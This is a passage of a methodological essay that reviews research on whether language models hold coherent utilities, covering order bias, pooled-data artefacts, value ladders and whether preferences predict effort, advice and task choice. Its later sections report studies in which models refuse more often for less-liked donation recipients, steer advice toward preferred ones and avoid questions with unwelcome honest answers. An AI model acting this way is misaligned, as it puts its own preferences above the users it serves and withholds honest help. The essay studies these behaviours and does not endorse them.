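Their main evidence is that averaging over both orders markedly raises held-out accuracy across a wide range of models. If answering "A" in both orders means the model is indifferent, then one half is the correct label for that pair, and correct labels should improve the fit. They give the example of GPT-4o, which answers "A" in both orders when the options are $3,000 and a car, but consistently takes the money when the sum is $10,000 and the car when it is $1,000. The NeurIPS version of the paper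 adds that the "sole factor of importance" is whether accuracy is high after averaging, and Mazeika and colleagues find that it is.

However, averaging would also raise accuracy if the order bias had nothing to do with indifference. Suppose a chooser follows a strict ranking, except that on 30% of pairs it answers "A" in both orders. If each pair appears once, in a random order, someone who knows the ranking will correctly predict 85% of the choices. Averaging over both orders turns the 30% into exact ties, and if researchers drop ties, accuracy rises to 100%. These figures are the same whether the 30% are the pairs on which the chooser is closest to indifferent or random pairs on which it ignored the options.

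If ties earn half credit instead, accuracy in this example stays at 85%. Any rise would have to come from better estimates of the utilities, or from near-ties that lean slightly towards the better option. The size of the improvement therefore depends partly on the paper's rule for scoring ties, which is unstated.

A pair of scales with one heavy pan shows the same pattern. The heavy pan sinks whenever the two objects weigh nearly the same. Weighing them again with the objects swapped corrects this error, which nobody would interpret as indifference.

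Besides accuracy after averaging, it also matters why the answers became more stable. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes earlier work on multiple-choice tests with known right answers. In that work, averaging each order of the options with its reverse made models' answers more stable, but partly because the models settled on the same wrong option.

### Tests that separate indifference from bias

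If "always A" means indifference, the two outcomes in such a pair should have similar utilities. Researchers can test this by fitting utilities only to pairs on which both orders agree, then comparing the utility gaps in "always A" pairs with those in the fitted pairs. Fitting the "always A" pairs as ties would pull their outcomes together and could produce the expected result by itself. If the gaps were as wide as in the fitted pairs, the indifference reading would be wrong.

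Buchanan and Foster come closest to this test in their study of investment portfolios. They showed seven open-weight models each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the portfolios had equal fitted utility. Position therefore matters most when the options are close, which is strong evidence against the idea that models ignore the options on a random selection of pairs.

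However, a constant bias toward one position would also decide only close choices. Buchanan and Foster treat position as a bias added to the model's logits, too weak to change the choice when the preference is strong. To tell such a bias apart from a position effect that signals indifference, researchers need to look at easy choices. There, a constant bias should still shift the log-odds without changing the choice, whereas an effect that signals indifference should disappear.

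The evidence is mixed on whether the push is the same size across trade-offs. For Llama 3.1 70B, the push averaged 0.56 in log-odds and varied by only about 0.07 between easier and harder trade-offs, so it looks roughly constant. For Gemma 2 9B, it averaged 0.79 and varied by 0.90, so the effect is more complicated. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models for written reasoning, the push became larger in all four and also changed direction in one.

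GPT-4o's answers show only that its switching point between money and a car lies somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000. Researchers could test every sum in between. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, and prefers more money to less, it should take $3,500 over the car. Suppose it instead answers "A" in both orders at every sum from $2,000 to $6,000. If those answers meant indifference, the car would be equal to both $2,000 and $6,000, although GPT-4o would surely take $6,000 over $2,000. Such indifference isn't transitive, so it would violate the definition of coherence that Mazeika and colleagues use. A better description would be that GPT-4o has no ranking between the car and those sums, much like Savage's child with the bicycle and the pony. The February 2025 version of their paper allows for such "preferential gaps", but a pooled rate of one half could reflect either a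 gap or a tie.

Researchers could also offer the model an answer that expresses no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds the answers "Equal" and "Depends" to moral dilemmas, counts them separately and leaves them out of the rankings. If "always A" expresses indifference, the model should answer "Equal" mostly on the pairs where it always answers "A" under forced choice. Many "Depends" answers on those pairs would suggest that the question was underspecified.

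There is no general reason to expect an undecided chooser to keep picking the same letter. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) assumes that an undecided person who has to choose either reconsiders until they reach a definite answer or picks at random. Either process would produce a mix of answers in each option order.

The portfolio results support Mazeika and colleagues' practical claim that order effects can coexist with an orderly ranking. Neither these results nor the rise in accuracy establishes that models have learned to use a letter to mean "no preference".

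### When pooling creates an order

Averaging can also produce a ranking that describes almost none of the data behind it. Wasson and colleagues found mostly weak or unstable results in single choice sets, and they also averaged each model's 12 sets. The averaged choices of four of the five models fitted both a single order and a mixture of orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 individual sets did.

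All four pooled rankings put violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, as most people in an earlier study did. But human raters had also judged the physical-care situation to be more severe than the loyalty situation in all six groups, so this agreement may partly reflect how bad the particular examples were rather than a shared ranking of the moral principles.

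Wasson and colleagues write that the pooled rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of the rankings from individual sets. This holds in their detailed results for DeepSeek and Grok, and also for Gemini, but GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is identical to its ranking of the fourth severity group in both presentation orders. An exact match is also a strict standard for rankings of seven items. DeepSeek's pooled ranking differs from one of its individual rankings only in the order of two adjacent items.

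Presentation order has a more serious effect. Reversing it changed the results in 26 of 30 cases, and in eight of these it changed whether the answers fitted a single ranking. The results stayed the same in three of GPT-5.2's six groups and one of DeepSeek's, but changed in every group for the other three models.

A mixture test is especially easy to pass after pooling. An average of mixtures is also a mixture, so averaging can create a fit but never remove one. Averaging also tends to pull rates towards one half, where almost any set of rates fits. With up to five options, any set of rates between one third and two thirds fits some mixture of rankings, even if the rates form cycles. A model that always answered "1" would have a pooled rate of one half on every pair. It would pass the mixture test, and also the single-order test with every item tied, even though its answers would not depend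 on the moral questions it was given.

### When pooling creates a cycle

Pooling can also destroy an order. A chooser who draws one of three rankings at random can produce a cycle, and so can a model that follows a different strict ranking under each of three wordings:

| Wording | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kayak | Horse | Mug |
| 2 | Horse | Mug | Kayak |
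| 3 | Mug | Kayak | Horse |

In the pooled data, the kayak beats the horse, the horse beats the mug and the mug beats the kayak, although the model's answers are never cyclic under any one wording. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, with wordings in place of voters. Chawla and colleagues trace the idea to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

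If the answers are noisy, averaging over two conditions is enough to produce a cycle, even when each condition fits a single order. In one condition of an example from Wasson and colleagues, x beats y 90% of the time, y beats z 60% and x beats z 90%, which fits the order x, y, z. In the other, the rates are 20%, 90% and 0%, which fits y, z, x. The averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, so x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

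Something similar may have happened to Llama 4 Maverick. Its 12 separate sets contained 14 cyclic triads out of 420, or about 3%. The average of those sets contained 11 out of 35, or 31%, more than you would expect from coin flips. Seven items can have at most 14 cyclic triads.

Analysing each prompt order separately can make coherent preferences look cyclic. Suppose a model prefers the mug to the horse and the horse to the kayak, each by log-odds of 0.8, and so prefers the mug to the kayak by 1.6. It also has a bias of 1 towards whichever option is shown first. Researchers show the kayak before the horse, the horse before the mug and the kayak before the mug. The bias outweighs the preference in the first two pairs, so the model chooses the kayak over the horse and the horse over the mug, each 55% of the time. It still chooses the mug over the kayak 65% of the time, which creates a cycle.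 Averaging over both orders removes the cycle and recovers the correct ranking.

This example also applies to the fixed-order controls of Chawla and colleagues, who found excess violations within each combination of wording and order. A constant position bias can cause such violations. Averaging both orders equally rules out that cause, but differences between wordings might still produce violations in the averaged data. Averaging the two orders separately for each wording would rule out both explanations.

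### Averages that vary less than coin flips

Pooling also changes the amount of noise in the data. If a model chooses the kayak with a probability of one half each time, the frequency over 20 answers has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If the model always answers "A", the frequency is exactly one half every time, with no variation at all. In general, suppose the rates in the two orders are p + δ and p − δ, with n answers split equally between them. Then:

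variance of the pooled rate = [p(1 − p) − δ²] / n

A null model that simulates a coin with probability p leaves out the δ² term, so it overstates the noise in the data. With rates of 90% and 10% in the two orders, the standard deviation for 20 answers is 6.7 percentage points, but the null model gives 11.

Chawla and colleagues simulate their pooled data by drawing all the answers for a pair from a single rate. The extra noise should add violations to the null model, which would make their test more likely to understate the excess than to exaggerate it. The same assumption can mislead in other comparisons. A model that always answered "A" would score exactly 50%, below the 58.7% average confidence of the coin-flipping baseline in Mazeika and colleagues, so it would look less decisive than a coin even though its answers never varied.

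Researchers can fix this by simulating the answers separately for each order and wording, and pooling them as they did with the real data. This accounts for sampling noise in the prompts they used, but not for how the results would vary with wordings they didn't try. If wording typically moves a choice rate by 15 points, an average over four wordings has a standard error of about 7.5 points, no matter how many answers they collect for each. A claim about the model's preferences beyond the tested wordings has to include that uncertainty.

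### Results to report for each condition

A study should report how well utilities fit within each combination of option order and wording, how well they fit after pooling, and how well utilities from one combination predict held-out choices in another. It should also report the share of pairs on which the model picked the same position in both orders. The table shows what these figures would be for four noiseless choosers, assuming utilities are estimated perfectly wherever the choices form a ranking.

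| Chooser | Accuracy within one order | Pooled data | Accuracy from one order to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a strict ranking | 100% | 100% accuracy | 100% |
| Follows a ranking, but answers "A" on 30% of pairs | 85% | 30% ties, 100% accuracy on the rest | 85% |
| Always answers "A", with random layout | 50% | All ties | 50% |
| Always answers "A", with layout following a fixed list | 100% | All ties | 0% |

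The bottom row can mislead anyone who analyses one order at a time. If option A is always the outcome that comes earlier on the researchers' list, a model that always answers "A" appears to rank the outcomes perfectly consistently, in the order of the list. Researchers should therefore randomise which outcome comes first in each pair, then reverse every pair for the other condition.

Wasson and colleagues' published rankings allow a rough test of prediction across presentation orders. The table below covers the severity groups in which a model's answers fitted a single ranking in both orders. It shows how many of the majority choices in one order match those predicted by the ranking from the other.

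| Model | Groups | Choices predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 101 of 105 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 75 of 84 | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 5 of 42 | 12% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 4 of 42 | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 1 of 21 | 5% |

These figures leave out the groups without a ranking in both orders, so they make the models look somewhat more consistent than they are. Even so, the rankings of Gemini, Grok and Llama nearly reverse when the order changes, while GPT-5.2's stay almost the same. In the groups that remain, the fit within one order would be perfect for all five models.

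A near-perfect reversal is odd enough to need checking. A strong preference for one position would produce it only if the layout of the pairs happened to follow the model's ranking, whereas a labelling mistake in the data for the reversed order would produce it with any layout. Wasson and colleagues have released the choice probabilities, so other researchers can look for such a mistake.

Predicting choices across wordings is also a stricter test than the correlations Mazeika and colleagues report between utilities for different wordings and languages. Those utilities are fitted to answers already averaged over both orders of the options, and they can correlate highly even if many outcomes with similar utilities switch rank. A direct test would be to fit utilities to one wording with the options in one order, then predict held-out pairs in another wording with the order reversed. If accuracy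 stayed near its level within a single condition, researchers could pool the data with much more confidence that the resulting ranking existed before averaging.

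## Whether the utilities extend to altered outcomes and other behaviour

Predicting choices between new pairs from a fixed list is the easiest generalisation test for fitted utilities, because each outcome has already appeared in dozens of comparisons and the language model answers the same question in the same format. Researchers can make the test harder by altering an outcome so that it clearly becomes better or worse, then checking whether its ranking against other outcomes moves the same way. This mainly tests whether the utilities reflect the content of the outcomes. To test whether the utilities guide what the model does, researchers can check whether they predict its behaviour when it isn't asked to compare outcomes, such as when it gives advice, picks a task or writes an essay.

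### Value ladders

If a chooser prefers a horse to a mug, it should also prefer a better horse to the mug. Ajayi and colleagues cite the philosopher Caspar Hare for this principle and built their seven-tier ladders to test it. In one ladder, the original outcome is that a human is happy for ten minutes. On the bottom tier, the human feels "a faint flicker of contentment", and on the top tier, they feel happier than they ever have before.

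Ajayi and colleagues first had each model compare the tiers of a ladder with one another, in both orders, which makes 42 choices per ladder. They then used the model's choices between the tiers and the 30 outside statements to get a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and statement, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if it never falls from one tier to the next, which they call *strict monotonicity*.

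The models picked the better tier in 97.3% of direct comparisons, but only 59.5% of the curves passed, meaning that they never fell. Across the 16 configurations, the pass rate ranged from 10.1% for the GLM-4.5 base model to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The table shows the pass rates of the six models tested both ways.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
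| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning helped five of the six models and hurt GLM-4.5. The gains were by far the largest in the GPT-5.4 family. Scores showed no clear trend with model size. GPT-5.4 mini beat the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that coherence emerges with scale, and suggest that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may make them more coherent. This suggestion is a guess, because the comparison includes only one family with three sizes.

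### How often a perfect chooser would fail

Strict monotonicity is a harsh measure because a single dip fails the whole curve. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a pass with a curve that rises through 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. Suppose those are a chooser's true rates, so its utility is perfectly monotone. With only 20 answers per tier, chance can easily put one tier's observed rate below the previous tier's. If the answers are independent, the observed curve will pass only 40% of the time.

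The table repeats the calculation for other choosers, none of which prefers a worse tier. In the second, third and fourth rows, each tier adds 0.5, 1 and 1.5 to the log-odds, respectively.

| True win rates from tier 1 to tier 7 (%) | Chance of passing (%) |
|---|---|
| 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75, 90 | 40 |
| 18, 27, 38, 50, 62, 73, 82 | 23 |
| 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 | 58 |
| 1, 5, 18, 50, 82, 95, 99 | 75 |
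| 50 at every tier | 0.2 |
| 98 at every tier | 11 |
| 100 at every tier | 100 |

A perfectly coherent chooser could therefore score anywhere from near 0% to 100%, depending on how steep its curves are and how close they lie to the extremes. The chooser in the third row would have a pass rate of 59.5%.

However, the answers in the experiment were not independent. Ajayi and colleagues used temperature 0, so a model should give nearly the same answer all ten times in each order. If a model chose with no randomness and a constant bias towards one position, then once a tier was good enough to win in a given order, every better tier would also win in that order. Its pooled curve could only step up from 0% to 50% to 100%, so it would never fail. Sampling noise is a good explanation for failures only where answers still vary at temperature 0, which should mostly happen near ties. Ajayi and colleagues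 report that win rates were mostly near 0 or 1, so I doubt that sampling noise explains most of the failures.

Wording is another source of noise, and it remains at temperature 0. A particular phrase may push the model towards or away from an option every time the question is asked. If each order's ten answers were copies of a single random draw, the chooser in the first row would pass only 24% of the time. Asking again would produce the same dips, but rewording the tiers would move them, so several paraphrases of each tier would be more useful than 20 repetitions.

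The paper's appendix defines two checks on noise, but the paper doesn't report results for either. The first resamples each curve 2,000 times at the observed rates and treats a pass rate below one half as a sign of real non-monotonicity. That threshold is too strict, since the perfectly monotone chooser in the first row would fall below it. The second check is much better. It counts drops between neighbouring tiers whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, so a drop from 20 wins out of 20 would count only if it reached 13 or fewer. Publishing those counts would answer most of the noise objection.

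The measure can also err by passing a model that hasn't shown it can tell the tiers apart, because a curve stays flat if the model prefers every version of an outcome to the outside statement, or none of them. For Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 80.1% of curves passed by never falling, but only 58.0% had a statistically significant trend. At least 22% of its curves, more than a quarter of its passes, therefore passed without one. For GPT-5.4 nano without reasoning, 86.1% of curves had a significant trend, but only 25.3% passed. Some of Opus's lead may come from strong preferences between topics, which keep its curves flat.

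The contrast between 97.3% and 59.5% is also less striking than it looks, because the first figure counts pairs and the second counts whole curves. If each of a curve's six steps independently had a 91.7% chance of not falling, 59.5% of curves would pass. If we also score the direct comparisons by whole ladders, the models got all 42 choices right on only 817 of 1,500 ladders, or 54%.

A dip in the curve also isn't always a preference cycle. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate failure with a cycle in which a model prefers tier 4 to tier 3, tier 3 to the outside option, and the outside option to tier 4. Such a cycle requires the curve to fall from above one half to below it. If tier 6 beats the outside option every time and tier 7 beats it 95% of the time, the curve fails even though the model still prefers both tiers to the outside option. These choices violate only strong stochastic transitivity,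 which people often violate too.

Some failures may come from flaws in the ladders. Ajayi and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check 146 candidate ladders, and they kept 100 that it could rank exactly and whose tiers it ordered correctly at least 95% of the time. A further check tested whether each step changed only the intended property. Only nine ladders passed on all six steps. Another 115 were inconclusive but stayed eligible, so at least 91 of the final 100 contain a step that was not confirmed to meet this standard.

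The original outcome, tier 4, is also worded more plainly than the versions that Opus wrote around it. "A human is happy for ten minutes" has seven words, while tier 3 has 22 and the top tier has 41. In the example in Ajayi and colleagues' slides, GLM-4.5 Hybrid compares levels of human happiness with saving one alligator, and its curve falls twice, including from tier 3 to tier 4. This is only one curve, but counting the falls at each step across all the ladders would show whether they are more common around tier 4.

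The low score of the GLM-4.5 base model is particularly hard to interpret. Ajayi and colleagues report that its trend runs the wrong way, but they also find significant trends in 87.4% of its curves, using a test that they describe as checking only for increases. Both results can't hold for most of the curves. The low score may be partly due to their scoring this model by its probabilities instead of counting its answers, since tiny dips that would vanish in a count of 20 could still make a curve fail.

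They argue that noise would affect all subjects equally, whereas pass rates without reasoning ranged from 38% for personal freedom to 68% for life and species. I don't find this convincing, because noise disrupts curves that pass through the middle of the scale but not flat ones, so it should affect some subjects more than others. The categories are also very small, with three ladders on personal freedom, four on life and species, and one on religion.

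The evidence supports a narrower finding, that models rank versions of an outcome well when shown them side by side. Their choices between those versions and outside options mostly follow the same order, but with more local reversals than a single fixed utility without noise would allow. On average, the best-fitting monotone curve accounts for 93% of the variation in win rates. A utility fitted to the original list should therefore extend to large improvements in an outcome much more reliably than to small ones.

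Ajayi and colleagues left out 17 outcomes in which the chooser receives between $1 and $100,000,000, because those differ only in quantity. These outcomes would have made a more convincing test. Nobody could dispute their order, and the wording hardly changes, so a drop in utility as the amount rises would be difficult to blame on the way utility was measured.

### Gambles, quantities and open questions

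Mazeika and colleagues have positive evidence that utilities extend beyond the comparisons used to define them. Their best case is the finding that more capable models come closer to the expected-utility rule for gambles. If a gamble L gives each outcome o with probability p(o), the rule is:

U(L) = Σ p(o) · U(o)

The same trend held for gambles with unstated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances.

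This test is demanding because fitting the utilities does not guarantee the result. The choice model treats a gamble like any other item, so a scale could order every outcome correctly and still put a 50:50 gamble far from the midpoint of its two prizes. But a small error is hard to interpret without a baseline. A chooser that placed each 50:50 gamble at a random point between its prizes would miss the midpoint by a quarter of the distance between them on average, so its error would be small whenever the prizes had similar utilities.

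A second way to extend the utilities is to vary the quantity in an outcome. Mazeika and colleagues did this to calculate exchange rates, and the models ranked the quantities in a sensible order. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had left one quantity out when fitting each curve and then predicted its utility. Part of the reason the logarithmic curves fit closely is that the researchers excluded goods whose average squared error exceeded 0.05, a typical error of about 0.22 on a scale that runs from roughly −3 to 3.

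Their study of delayed rewards has the same limitation. Models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a *hyperbolic* discount curve, in which a reward loses value quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. The main analysis excluded models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve.

The free-choice test changes the format of the answer. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as the one about the burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. If each question had ten options, a random choice would do so 10% of the time, and the result would be a substantial success. But Mazeika and colleagues don't report how many options each question had. A model could also beat chance without caring about any of the paintings, by naming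 the most famous one in both formats. Checking how often the reply matches a different model's top choice would provide a useful baseline.

The test is evidence against the view that the rankings exist only when a model must answer "A" or "B". But it is still similar to the original question, because the model gives a hypothetical choice that has no consequences.

### Whether preferred outcomes lead to better work

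Zhou and Ackerman moved much further from the original question in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They set up a competition in which the prize was funding for an outcome from the top or bottom third of a model's own ranking. The seven models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated from Chinese. The two versions of each prompt differed only in the promised outcome.

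Three language models judged each pair of entries in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes, and the majority decided the winner. Over 8,400 pairs, with ties left out, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. If the utilities had acted as strong incentives, this figure should have been well above 50%.

Zhou and Ackerman used three other comparisons to rule out two explanations for the null result, that the models had no room to improve and that the judges couldn't tell good work from bad.

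| Comparison | Wins for the first version (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2 | 48.7–53.6 |
| Direct request for effort against no request | 76.8 | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2 | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.5 | 35.7–45.3 |

Requests for effort also changed the texts measurably, making incident reports 66 words longer on average. Reports for preferred and less preferred outcomes differed by less than two words on average. The size of the gap in utility had no detectable effect, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models did no better work with the prospect of saving 1,000 people than in a competition with no stated prize.

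Zhou and Ackerman also report that none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant benefit from preferred outcomes. This is limited evidence against a benefit, because each combination had at most 300 comparisons and, after correction for 28 tests, needed a win rate of around 59% to reach significance. The overall interval is better evidence, and it is consistent with at most a small average effect.

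The stakes may not have seemed real to the model. In *do llms have desires*, a discussion of the experiment on the forum LessWrong, one commenter says it is hard to make an essay task realistic while telling the model that human lives depend on it. The reply is that emphasizing the stakes more heavily would reveal what the researchers wanted, which would change the model's behaviour for other reasons. Both points seem right to me. But disbelief can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of promise did lower the quality of the work when the cause was harmful.

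That last result complicates the conclusion. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, rather than causes from the fitted rankings. The less preferred outcomes in the main test were often good ones, such as saving one person instead of 1,000. Outcomes may therefore affect effort only when a model regards them as bad. Adding harmful causes to the original list and fitting utilities to them would show whether the ranking predicts how much the quality falls.

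Other work on prompts points to a similar asymmetry. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), demotivating prompts reliably reduced effort and performance, while motivating ones had mixed effects that varied by model. In every model except Llama 3, the threat of losing money raised effort more than the promise of gaining it.

*Artificial Effort* (2026) found that offers of money had no effect on accuracy in cognitive tasks, and argues that language models have no effort to adjust, because each query sets off a fixed computation whatever the prompt says about pay. This does not explain the null result for utilities, because the models in Zhou and Ackerman's study wrote longer and more careful answers when asked directly. They could have tried harder for the outcomes they ranked highly, but did not.

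### Advice, persistence and games

Preferences can affect behaviour in ways other than effort. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) measured five frontier models' preferences between entities, then examined three kinds of behaviour in conversations with a simulated user. The prompts contained no instructions to act on those preferences.

All five models gave donation advice that matched their preferences, and all five refused more often when asked to recommend donating to an entity they liked less. The effects on performance were much weaker. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two models were slightly more accurate when the work was linked to an entity they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no significant difference. Slama and colleagues found no effect on complex tasks that the models carried out as agents.

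This fits the essay experiment well. Advising someone where to donate requires the model to compare possible recipients, which is close to the task that produced the preference data, while answering a factual question requires no such comparison. Fitted utilities may therefore predict behaviour best on tasks that require judging which outcome is better.

*Value Leakage* (2026) gives reason not to assume that the null results generalize. In one experiment, how long models persisted in a task that earned a donation depended on who would receive the money. The analysis covers 50 attempts per condition and excludes refusals, so if models refused more often for some recipients, the remaining attempts may not be fully comparable. Persistence also differs from quality, since a model might stop early for a cause it disfavours but work to its usual standard until then.

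Games can test the fitted utility values themselves, because those values predict specific moves. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to answers about possible results and used them to predict choices in the last round of several games. No later rounds remained, so the predictions didn't depend on how far ahead a model planned. The predictions covered the player's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the effect on the environment. The most consistent errors concerned the player's own payoff. For the partner and the environment, the size of the error depended on the game and the model. Preferences that fit a model's answers well can therefore mispredict how it will play, even when the answers and the games involve the same payoffs.

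A study can be labelled "revealed preference" without observing behaviour. *Mind the Gap* compares a model's ranking of 16 abstract values with a ranking derived from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas, where each chosen action counts as a win for the values that support it. This tests whether the abstract ranking holds in concrete cases, but the actions are hypothetical.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

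In the study by Wang and colleagues, the 20 models had to carry out the tasks they picked, so their choices had consequences. They chose between long and short versions of the same task, between questions to answer, and between pieces of professional work, such as tasks from real estate or technical services.

The models' preferences were typically strong enough to imply that they would choose the most popular kind of question over the least popular 97% of the time. Models liked explaining concepts and disliked recommending products and making ethical judgements. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. When other features were equal, the odds were about 6 to 1 against their choosing the most uncomfortable ones. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the cycle rate.

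The trend for cycles is less secure for professional work than for questions. Excluding models with a strong bias towards one position left a correlation of −0.60 for questions, but only −0.25 for professional work, which was not significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because they consider cycles incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for describing behaviour, but the filtered results are better evidence of whether the preferences themselves become more orderly.

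The most interesting result is that what models wrote when free to choose predicted which work they would accept. Wang and colleagues first let the models write whatever they liked. They then had a language model compose "leisure" questions that would call for similar texts, and mixed these with real questions from the website Quora. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all the others. A simpler explanation is that models favour well-written questions, and a language model had written the leisure questions. Rewriting the Quora questions in the same polished style would help to show which explanation is right.

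The study shows that orderly preferences can govern what a model does next. But its utilities were fitted to the task choices, so it doesn't show that utilities fitted to choices between hypothetical outcomes would have predicted what the models chose to do. Asking the same models which tasks they would prefer, without having them do any, would link this work to the research on hypothetical choices. Having to do the task may also make less difference to a model than to a person, since we don't know whether a tedious task is a burden to a model.

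### Two readings of the gap

Fitted utilities could be artefacts of the question format. On this interpretation, the model has to choose, does so by some consistent procedure, and the resulting scale plays no role in its other behaviour. The essay experiment supports this, as does the earlier finding that GPT-4o valued lives equally once it could answer "neutral". But if the utilities were purely artefacts, they should not predict free-form answers or donation advice. The interpretation also doesn't explain why the utilities of gambles approach expected utilities.

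On the other reading, the utilities are real evaluations that do not act as incentives. A translator, for example, may have firm political views but translate an opponent's speech as well as any other. Developers train assistants to do good work for whoever asks, so a model could have definite views about which outcomes are better and still work equally hard for all of them. The results on advice, effort and harmful causes fit this reading fairly well. The local reversals on the value ladders suggest that the evaluations are rough, and in the games they don't always predict choices either.

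I think the second reading is more likely for broad preferences, such as those between very good and very bad outcomes. For close comparisons and surprising exchange rates, the format may still account for much of the result.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences which look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern, because they don't motivate the models. This is too reassuring if the preferences shape advice, since a model that steers donations towards the recipients it prefers can do harm without putting in more effort. They also acknowledge that they did not test the latest frontier models, and training on long tasks might tie a model's effort more closely to how it evaluates outcomes.

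An allocation experiment could help show whether the fitted ranking is an artefact of forced choice or an evaluation that does not act as an incentive. Researchers could give a model a budget to divide among several causes as a minor part of a larger office task, and let it split the money equally or ask its employer. If the ranking is an artefact, it should have little influence on the division. If it is an evaluation, the money should follow the ranking while the quality of the rest of the work stays the same.
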